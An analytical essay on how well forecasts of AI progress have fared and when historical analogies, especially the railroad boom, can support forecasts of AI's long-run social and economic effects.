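Researchers have scored many forecasts about modern AI, nearly all of which looked one to three years ahead. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

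Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this result and those on three standard tests of AI models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

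On all 38 questions together, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, which favour such rules.

The tournament's organisers also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future deserve the most trust. They found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Tetlock's nuclear specialists did keep their early advantage for 25 years, but we can't yet pick the best forecasters of AI's long-run effects from their short-run scores.

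The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, has had similar trouble forecasting AI capability. In spring 2026 its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The new Anthropic model that METR tested in May came close to that before the survey closed.

A larger group forecast 2025 more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected it to advance quickly. Their median forecasts were close on several tests. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecast was too high on a test of software repairs (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low on a test of hacking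 skills (62%, against an actual 82%). Respondents chose to answer a newsletter's survey, so they may have been unusually well informed about recent trends.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the company heads promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. He also scored his own forecasts from March 2025 and found them too slow.

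Long-range forecasts of AI capability have moved so much that they can't all have been accurate. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and their date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years. They also found that forecasters using other methods had moved in the same direction, so the shift probably reflects more than the survey's wording. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a 13-year shift within one year suggests that the earlier date should have had a very wide margin of error.

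### "AI 2027" and its revisions

Few AI forecasts are as detailed or as easy to score as *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It describes, step by step, how AI might progress from mid-2025 until AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought a long delay was possible.

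In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a step that took 12 months in the scenario would take about 18. By July 2026, further data had raised their estimate to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on a test of software repairs was behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. Most of the scenario's descriptions of how AI products would work and sell were accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast, but they published their calculations for others to check.

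So far this is a good result for such a specific story, although the scenario's most dramatic events still lay ahead. The forecasters' later revisions show how unstable such forecasts can be. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group had hardly changed its dates and felt "somewhat more confident".

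Three months later, the group changed its forecast sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their fastest forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They now all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

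METR's estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, and the group's new forecast may also be wrong. But people who study AI progress full-time and expected it to be fast were still surprised, within three months, by the quantity they had built a model to predict. Any forecast of society in 2075 that starts from a date for superhuman AI depends on an estimate that can change this quickly.

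### Forecasts of AI's effects on society

Forecasters in the 2025 survey were less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about AI models' test results. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions.

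These errors are only suggestive, since they concern two questions over a single year. But they show that a forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do while underestimating how much people will pay for it and overestimating how much they will worry about it. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve but overestimated how quickly industry would adopt climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

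AI's capabilities have grown much faster than its measured economic effects. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Two months later, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Employment has changed more in some occupations. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) found that the world's call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023.

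The comparison is not quite fair, because a national economy can't change as fast as a test score, which can go from 5% to 97.6% in a year. Still, as with radiology, knowing the test scores in advance would have helped little in predicting the economic effect. The slow economic change so far doesn't rule out a large long-run effect, since firms may take years to reorganise around a new technology.

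Expectations about that long-run effect are changing as well. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has twice asked experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on Silver's scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century. In nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The panel also asks narrower questions that can be checked later, such as what share of new staff at 15 leading technology companies will have a year's experience or less in 2026, 2030 and 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expects the share to stay close to its current low level.

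The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the LEAP panel as a three-year project, so it will finish more than a decade before its forecasts for 2040 come due. The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. They include labour force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and will let researchers check eight-year forecasts of some of AI's social effects.

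AI systems may become better long-range forecasters. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, but that how well they do on other kinds of question is an open problem. Standard questions are usually resolved within months, so success on them is little evidence of skill over 25 years.

Some generational forecasts about earlier kinds of AI can now be checked. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. No generational forecast about modern AI can be checked yet. The methods behind today's systems became dominant only after 2012, so even a 25-year forecast from that year can't be checked until 2037.

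## When can a historical analogy support a forecast?

In the meantime, people who want evidence about AI's long-run effects often turn to earlier technologies. A historical analogy is an inference from what happened with an earlier technology to what will happen with AI. Unlike analogue forecasting, it usually relies on one or two cases that somebody chose because they seemed similar to AI, and the similarities may not matter to the forecast.

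### The form of the argument

Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the new case the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an analogical argument goes roughly like this:

1. The source has features A and outcome B.
2. The target also has features A.
3. Therefore the target will probably have outcome B.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Nobody has found a general rule that separates good arguments of this form from bad ones, and counting similarities doesn't work. For example, scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so life is more likely on the earlier, warmer Mars, even though it was less like Antarctica.

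The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The shared features must be causally connected to the outcome in the source, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once used the flow of fluids to understand heat. The total quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, so Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that the total quantity of heat can change.

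Paul Bartha loosened these conditions in 2010. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome, but this connection can be a strong correlation or a mathematical proof instead of a known cause. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and there must be no critical difference between the two. A technology forecast therefore usually requires that the shared features produced the outcome in the source and that no known difference would stop them from producing it again.

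### A lightning rod, an oil port and jobs

Benjamin Franklin made a sound argument of this kind in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, such as giving light, melting metals and passing through them. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he inferred that pointed metal would probably attract lightning too. His argument would have failed Hesse's test because he knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction, but it passes Bartha's because the properties reliably occurred together and nobody knew of a difference that would matter. Franklin also asked for an experiment, and in 1752 French experimenters drew sparks from a pointed iron rod during a thunderstorm.

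*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives an example of an unsound analogy. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied on the record of only one other site, the British oil port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

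The argument failed at its first premise, however similar the two harbours were, because nobody yet knew the outcome at the harbour used for comparison. A port with a 2% chance of a major spill each year has a 74% chance of going 15 years without one. Analogies for AI have the same weakness when the earlier technology's long-run effects are still uncertain.

A common argument about jobs is harder to judge. Earlier machines did not cause permanent mass unemployment, so AI won't either. The argument holds only if displaced workers can again move to tasks that machines can't do, and nobody knows whether they can. A forecaster can allow for this doubt:

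P(B) = m × q + (1 − m) × r

Here m is the probability that the old mechanism still works for AI, q is the probability of the outcome if it does, and r is the probability if it doesn't. Suppose q is 90% and r is 30%. The chance that employment recovers is then 78% if m is 80%, but 42% if m is 20%. The history of earlier machines is good evidence about q but not about m, which depends on what AI will be able to do, so two people who agree about the history can still make very different forecasts.

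### The reference class problem

Using many past cases instead of one gives a base rate, but forecasters then have to decide which cases to include. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 45-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons is to die within ten years. The insurer has a death rate for smokers and another for marathon runners, but too few people in its records do both to calculate a rate for them. It could narrow the class to people exactly like her, but then she would be the only member. Philosophers have discussed this difficulty since the 19th century and call it the reference class problem.

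The choice of reference class can change a forecast about AI almost completely. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander constructs two base rates for the risk that AI kills everyone. The first is about 0%, because none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. The second uses the dozen or so occasions when a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and it is about 100% because, by his account, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time.

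Statistical caution hardly narrows the gap. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the probability of an outcome that has occurred s times in n cases as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 1% for the inventions (1/102) and 93% for the species (13/14). A forecaster could average the two, but the result would depend mostly on the weights. Giving the inventions 70% of the weight produces a risk of about 29%, and giving them 95% produces about 6%.

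Both counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so survivors will always count zero. Some of the earlier species may have gradually evolved into their successors rather than been wiped out by them. Fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* coexisted in East Africa for about half a million years. Also, no earlier species designed its successor or could test it first.

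Alexander mentions that users of the forum LessWrong call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". He thinks that choosing between base rates requires an argument for why one is better. The best argument would concern what caused the outcomes. Past inventions had no aims of their own, and people could usually stop using a dangerous one or make it safer. Successor species fed and reproduced without anyone's help and competed with their predecessors for land and food. Expecting people to keep control of AI systems is therefore a reason to prefer the inventions, while expecting the systems to pursue their own goals and compete for resources is a reason to prefer the species. Evidence about control, such as whether developers can detect and correct misbehaviour in AI agents, is more useful for making this choice than a longer list of inventions.

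Forecasters may also prefer a class because it has predicted well before. An insurer can choose this way because it has thousands of customers. If two ways of grouping them lead to different forecasts for many people, the insurer will eventually learn from death records that at least one is wrong. Forecasters can't check their classes this way for AI's effect on the world, but they can at least choose a class before calculating its base rate, which makes it harder to pick one for the answer it gives.

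### Whether analogies make forecasts more accurate

Green and Armstrong tested analogies as a forecasting method and published the final results in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They recruited experts by email and sent them short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over water. They disguised the conflicts that had already ended so the experts would not simply remember what happened. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes.

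Some experts just chose the outcome they expected. Others listed similar cases they knew of, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity to the conflict, and matched each case's result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then took the outcome of the most similar case as that expert's forecast. The table shows how often the forecasts were right, averaged over the eight conflicts.

| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
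|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and structured analogies 57%. In 22 cases, experts overruled their own analogies and forecast a different outcome. They were right in 25% of those cases, but would have been right in 45% if they had followed the analogies.

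These results are encouraging for such a simple procedure, but eight conflicts are a small sample, and the experts were not randomly assigned to methods. People who can recall two similar disputes, one from their own experience, may also know more about the conflict. Even so, Green and Armstrong found that experts with more years as conflict specialists did not make more accurate structured forecasts.

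Reference class forecasting makes more statistical use of many past cases. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli schools. He asked everyone how long a proposal would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such work to recall similar teams. The colleague said that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had known about the other teams when he gave his first, much shorter estimate, but had not thought to use that knowledge.

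The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a method for large projects. Planners collect completed projects of the same type, find out how far each exceeded its budget, and adjust their estimate to match. An early use, in 2004, was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a basic cost of £255 million. Its promoters had added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Among 46 earlier rail projects, half had overrun by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. On that record, the promoters would have needed about £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within budget.

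The city later combined parts of this line with another and then shortened the route, which opened in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. The plans had changed so much that the final cost is not a clean test of the method. The reference class correctly indicated that the promoters were too optimistic, but its cautious estimate was still far too low.

Both methods rely on cases that have ended. Pay disputes are settled and tram lines open, so experts know how earlier ones turned out and researchers can test whether the methods improve forecasts. AI's effect on society is a single, worldwide case that is still unfolding, so the methods are more useful for parts of the problem, such as how far data centres will exceed their budgets or how a particular strike over AI will end.

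### Predicting, exploring, warning and persuading

People compare AI to many things besides earlier machines. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies and sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. The analogies include a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon and a "blurry JPEG of the web". He doesn't try to find the best one, because an analogy that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

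Prediction requires the strongest analogy, one that passes Hesse's or Bartha's test. An analogy that only suggests something to investigate can be much weaker. Charles Darwin thought the breeding of farm animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that was enough for him to check whether natural selection explained the facts. Comparing AI to climate change can similarly prompt researchers to ask whether countries will leave others to bear the cost of safety, but it gives them little reason to expect AI to change society at the pace of climate change. In 1965 a group of scholars compared the American space programme with the railroad, also to find questions to investigate.

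Even an exploratory analogy can waste effort if people hold on to it too long. Some 19th-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. For years they looked for musical harmonics in the spectra of the elements, until quantum theory explained the spectra differently.

A warning needs a plausible route to serious harm, even if that harm is unlikely. During roughly the first 50 years of Britain's Industrial Revolution, output grew while many workers' wages stagnated, though economic historians disagree about how long this lasted. This gives governments a good reason to watch who gains from AI, but it doesn't support a forecast that wages will stagnate until 2075, because today's voters and welfare states could respond in ways that early factory workers could not.

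Analogies can also persuade people without giving them any evidence. Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that stories such as the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into the space race, are central to how governments regulate AI. Analogies are contested in court too. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders of the systems compared them to an art inspector who takes measurements, which would make copyright infringement harder to prove.

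It is less clear how much a comparison changes people's minds. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read descriptions of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Readers of the "virus" version were more likely to favour public-health measures, but most still wanted tougher law enforcement. The danger for forecasters is that people repeat a persuasive analogy until it seems like evidence. Maas warns that choosing one comparison hides the alternatives and may leave out an important feature of the technology.

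### Technologies that arrive in clusters

The largest changes in history may not have come from single technologies, though forecasters usually compare AI to one technology at a time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of change in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and relations between states but affected most of the economy much less. Electricity changed most areas of life. They argue that only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the nature of civilisation and the long-run course of human welfare.

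They find no clear evidence that any one technology has caused a change of that third kind. Historians disagree about how much steam power mattered by itself, and the industrial revolution also involved factories, railways and new ways of organising work. If AI's effects are on that scale, no single technology is a full precedent, and there are only two earlier revolutions to learn from. However, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think one technology may have started each revolution, farming the first and steam the second. They also suggest that AI may itself be a cluster of technologies, because the same methods produce systems for language, vision and robotics.

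A forecaster could compare AI to different technologies for different parts of the question, such as one for how fast firms adopt AI and another for how governments compete over it. But this approach, like the separate records of adoption, job losses and regulation, leaves out how the parts affect one another. Those interactions may have been a large part of what happened during the industrial revolution.

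### A checklist for technology analogies

The questions below apply Bartha's test to technology. The fourth draws on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's idea of "practically irreversible" change. They use the term for changes, such as society's dependence on electricity, that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it has.

| Feature | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
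| Mechanism | What produced the outcome in the earlier case, and will it operate with AI? | Other similarities add little or nothing |
| Speed | Will people have as long to adapt as they did then? | Workers may cope with a change over 40 years but not over five |
| Control | Who could direct or stop the earlier technology, and could it act without them? | A remedy that relied on human control may fail if AI systems act on their own |
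| Reversibility | Could people undo their mistakes, and can they with AI? | Learning by trial and error requires a chance to try again |
| Who responds | Which workers, firms and governments shaped the outcome, and do their counterparts have similar power? | The same technology can have different effects if other people are in a position to resist or exploit it |

Whether a historical analogy can support a forecast depends on the outcome being forecast. The history of a machine that could never act on its own may help predict how long a factory takes to reorganise around a new tool, but it is a poor guide to whether people will keep control of AI.

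## How far does the railroad analogy help?

Commentators often compare AI investment with the railroads. Wooldridge (2025), in *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past*, finds the parallels between the two booms extraordinary. Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, interviews the historian Richard White about the companies that built railroads across the United States after 1862.

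People who compare AI to railroads usually argue that investors spend heavily before there is enough demand to pay for what they build, and a crash ruins many of them. The infrastructure survives, and the economy reorganises around it over the next few decades. The analogy could be good for one part of this argument and poor for the other, because the investment and crash are about a few years of finance, while the reorganisation is about society over generations.

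### Size, finance and lifespan

Britain's largest railway boom came in the mid-1840s, and railway investment reached about 7% of GDP in 1847. Shareholders supplied most of the money. They paid for their shares in instalments, so many still owed payments when prices fell. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved.

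American companies relied more on debt. White told Thompson that the men behind the transcontinental lines avoided using their own money whenever they could. Congress gave them loans and land, and they raised the rest by selling bonds, many of them in Europe. Buyers were wary, so a company might receive only $75 or $80 for a $100 bond. Eastern railroad managers had calculated from the start that these lines would have too little traffic to be profitable. Jay Cooke was financing one of the lines, and in 1873 his bank failed. Tiarsmith (2026) writes in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that this led to more than 100 railroad bankruptcies and a five-year depression, though financial trouble in Europe also contributed.

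AI investment is on a comparable scale. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about double the average for 2009 to 2024. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that investment in AI data centres and their power supply will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. If firms build about as much as he expects, that would exceed every earlier American infrastructure boom, including the railroads. The projected average is about half the share of GDP that Britain spent on railways in 1847, although comparing a single peak year with an eight-year average exaggerates the difference.

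In November 2025 Thompson could still cite an important difference from the railroads: technology companies had paid for most data centres with their own cash. He added that this might be changing fast, and it was. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that five large technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier. He expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

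The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

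AI companies are less clearly building ahead of demand. The western railroads ran through places that produced little to carry, whereas AI already has more than a billion users, and Klein describes a tight supply of chips and memory. But a chip shortage shows only that data-centre builders want more chips, not that users will eventually pay enough to cover the cost. In the late 1840s, British railway shareholders' dividends fell even though the trains carried more passengers each year.

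The analogy is weakest on how long the assets last. Railway companies spent much of their money on land, embankments, tunnels and bridges, and trains still use many of them. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which large cloud companies typically write off over five or six years. If the equipment lasts six years, everything else lasts thirty, and both lose value steadily, the campus would be worth about 22% of its cost after ten years. By the same method, a railway whose assets lasted sixty years would be worth 83%. After a crash, whoever bought the data centres cheaply would get useful buildings and power connections but would soon need new chips.

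### What people foresaw and what they missed

A forecaster in the 1820s had none of this history, so predictions made before railways spread are a better guide to what an observer of AI can see now.

Some people foresaw the main effect, faster travel, early. In 1813 the American inventor Oliver Evans predicted that steam carriages would carry people between cities at 15 or 20 miles an hour. He said a traveller could leave Washington in the morning and have breakfast in Baltimore, dinner in Philadelphia and supper in New York the same day. In 1825 London's *Quarterly Review* ridiculed the idea that locomotives could go twice as fast as stagecoaches, but four years later the *Rocket* reached about 30 miles an hour.

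Predictions about horses were less accurate. Thomas Gray, who campaigned for a national rail network, wrote in the title of his 1820 book that steam would "supersede the necessity of horses in all public vehicles". Railways did put most long-distance stagecoaches out of business. But horses still carried people and goods to and from the stations, and farming, which also relied on horses, spread along the new lines. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 20 million in 1910. Cars and tractors then replaced most of them, and by 1960 about 3 million were left.

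Someone who studied this record in 1910 would have had 70 years of evidence that mechanical transport increases demand for horses, and would have made a very bad forecast. A forecaster who relies on two centuries of rising employment to predict that AI will create enough new work could make the same mistake, although workers can retrain and vote.

Other effects would have been hard even to ask about in 1830. Early promoters do not seem to have expected railroads to change how people kept time. Towns set their clocks by the sun, and the differences between them hardly mattered until trains had to follow a timetable. British railway companies began adopting London time in the 1840s, and American railroads divided the United States into time zones in November 1883.

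According to White, Americans also expected the transcontinental railroads to bring competition and small farms, but the railroads created huge corporations that dominated the economy. Thompson cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who argued that the railroad and the telegraph made large, professionally managed companies necessary. Accidents hastened the shift to professional management. After two passenger trains collided in Massachusetts in 1841, the Western Railroad gave each of its managers a defined area of responsibility. Congress did not create the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads until 1887, 57 years after the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad began carrying passengers.

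Long experience with railroads did not make people much better at predicting transport. According to Natural History (2006), George Daniels, an official of the New York Central railroad, wrote around 1900 that transport could hardly improve as much in the 20th century as it had in the 19th. He also predicted affordable tourism around the world, which came about largely through air travel. At least 20,000 intercity passenger trains ran in the United States in 1929, but fewer than 900 did by August 1967, according to American Heritage.

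### How hindsight distorts the comparison

People who compare AI with railways today already know which parts of railway history mattered, so they can pick out the crash of 1873 or the rise of the corporation and look for something similar in AI. Evans and Gray could not know which effects of railways would matter, and nobody can know this about AI, because its most important effects may be ones that nobody is watching.

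Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook how freely people can choose which point in railway history matches AI today. Suppose 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, corresponds to 1830, when the first intercity railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester. If AI follows the British pattern, AI shares would peak in 2037. If it follows the American one, the equivalent of the 1873 crash would come in 2065 and federal regulation in 2079. But if 2026 corresponds to 1845, when British railway shares peaked, the crash is due now. Railway history can't show which match is right because it contains no information about AI's progress or how much money AI will earn.

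People choose the railway as an analogy with hindsight, knowing that it succeeded. In 1831 a parliamentary committee reported favourably on steam carriages for ordinary roads, which had inventors and investors behind them but soon disappeared. Steam carriages are now little remembered, so few people compare AI with them. Anyone who starts from the railway assumes that AI will be one of the technologies that succeed, which is part of what a forecast should establish.

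### How much difference did the railroads make?

Even with hindsight, economists disagree about how much the railroads did for the American economy. Many historians once considered them indispensable to its growth. Fogel's *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, which presented his early results, began by describing how influential this view had become. Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel prize, tested it fully in a book of 1964. He asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods by the next best means, mostly boats and wagons, and called the answer the "social saving":

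social saving = Σ q × (cost without railroads − cost by rail)

Here q is the quantity in each shipment. If a farmer paid $300 to send his grain by rail and would have paid $500 by wagon and canal, the saving is $200. Fogel's total came to about 2.7% of national output. He considered this kind of figure an upper limit, because without railroads people would have moved fewer goods over long distances and dug more canals.

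A difficulty with measuring the effect is that a new line changes business in places it never reaches. A farm town gains when a distant city joins the network, and may lose when a rival town does. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this by calculating every county's "market access" from the cheapest freight routes to all other counties. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, gives a simple approximation:

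market access of county c ≈ Σ L_d / (τ_cd)^θ

L_d is the population of another county d. τ_cd is the cost of trading with it, where 1.1 means shipping adds 10% to the price of goods. θ measures how quickly trade declines as that cost rises. If θ is 8 and shipping adds 50%, a city of 100,000 people contributes about 3,900 to a county's market access. A railroad that cuts the added cost to 10% raises the contribution to about 46,700.

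Donaldson and Hornbeck found that farmland became more valuable where market access improved. They estimated that removing all the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that more canals or better roads would have made up little of the loss. The 60% loss amounts to about 3.2% of national output, close to Fogel's figure despite the different method.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, reached a much larger estimate by studying manufacturing. Fogel's method assumes that firms already use labour, materials and capital up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it produced. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that the typical county's manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on these inputs for every dollar of revenue. Firms were too small, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or kept their prices high. When railroads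 brought them new customers, each extra dollar of sales therefore added about 20 cents to the economy beyond its cost, a gain Fogel did not count.

The table shows each study's estimate of how much the economy would have lost in 1890. The last column converts the loss into a delay, assuming the economy grew 3.5% a year.

| Study | What it measures | Loss without railroads | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
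| Fogel | Extra transport costs, including lost farmland | 2.7% | 10 months |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lost value of farmland | 3.2% | 11 months |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same US population | Lost productivity | 5.5% | 20 months |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller US population | Lost productivity | 27% | 9 years |

Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 5.5% leaves out the direct saving on transport. Adding Fogel's 2.7% for that saving brings the total to 8.2%, about three times his estimate. Their 27% comes from the same data but a different assumption about immigration. Many immigrants might never have come to a country without railroads, so this estimate lets the population shrink until workers are as well off as they were with railroads. According to Hornbeck, the loss would still be 24% if the extra canals Fogel proposed had replaced the railroads.

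The estimates span a tenfold range partly because these economists answer different questions. Anyone who predicts that AI will matter as much as the railroads has to choose between those questions too. The largest gap in the table depends on how millions of people would have responded, and people's responses are also the hardest part of AI's future to know. The economists could use census records from 1860 to 1890, but forecasters have no such records for the 2050s.

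Hornbeck and Rotemberg also help explain how railroads could ruin investors and still enrich the country. They estimate that by 1890 each dollar invested in the railroads brought society a return of 48% a year. The companies captured only 7% of that return, or about 3.4% a year on each dollar invested.

### A forecast of the space age from the railroad

In the 1960s a group of scholars tried to use the railroad to forecast the effects of spaceflight. Coopersmith (2008), in *Remembering the Space Age*, tells how NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences $181,000 in 1962 to study the long-run consequences of the space programme. The Academy's committee thought the railroad was the most promising precedent. It asked Bruce Mazlish, a historian at MIT, to find authors for eight papers, each to study the railroad's effects in one area and then look for similar effects of spaceflight.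 MIT Press published the papers in 1965 as *The Railroad and the Space Program*.

Mazlish had doubts about the method from the beginning. He warned that analogies easily turn into myths, which can mislead people as well as guide them. Some events also can't be repeated because they change how people see the world. The railroad had already altered people's sense of distance, so rockets could not surprise them in the same way. He was tempted to say that an analogy has scientific value only if it allows for trends over time and compares whole systems, with all their connections, instead of two isolated features.

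He still drew the general conclusions that every such invention helps some places and harms others, that its effects change as it develops, and that its results depend strongly on the country that adopts it. Coopersmith thinks these conclusions have held up well. They would be useful reminders for someone studying AI, but they don't show which places AI will harm or when.

The contributors made few forecasts. Most wrote about the railroad and added at most a few paragraphs on space. The economist Kenneth Boulding compared these additions to the ritual praise of Marxism-Leninism in otherwise sensible Russian books. Coopersmith concludes that the volume was useless to NASA's policymakers, though this was partly because the project was badly organised. The contributors never met to discuss their work, and nobody arranged a conference with the managers who were supposed to use it.

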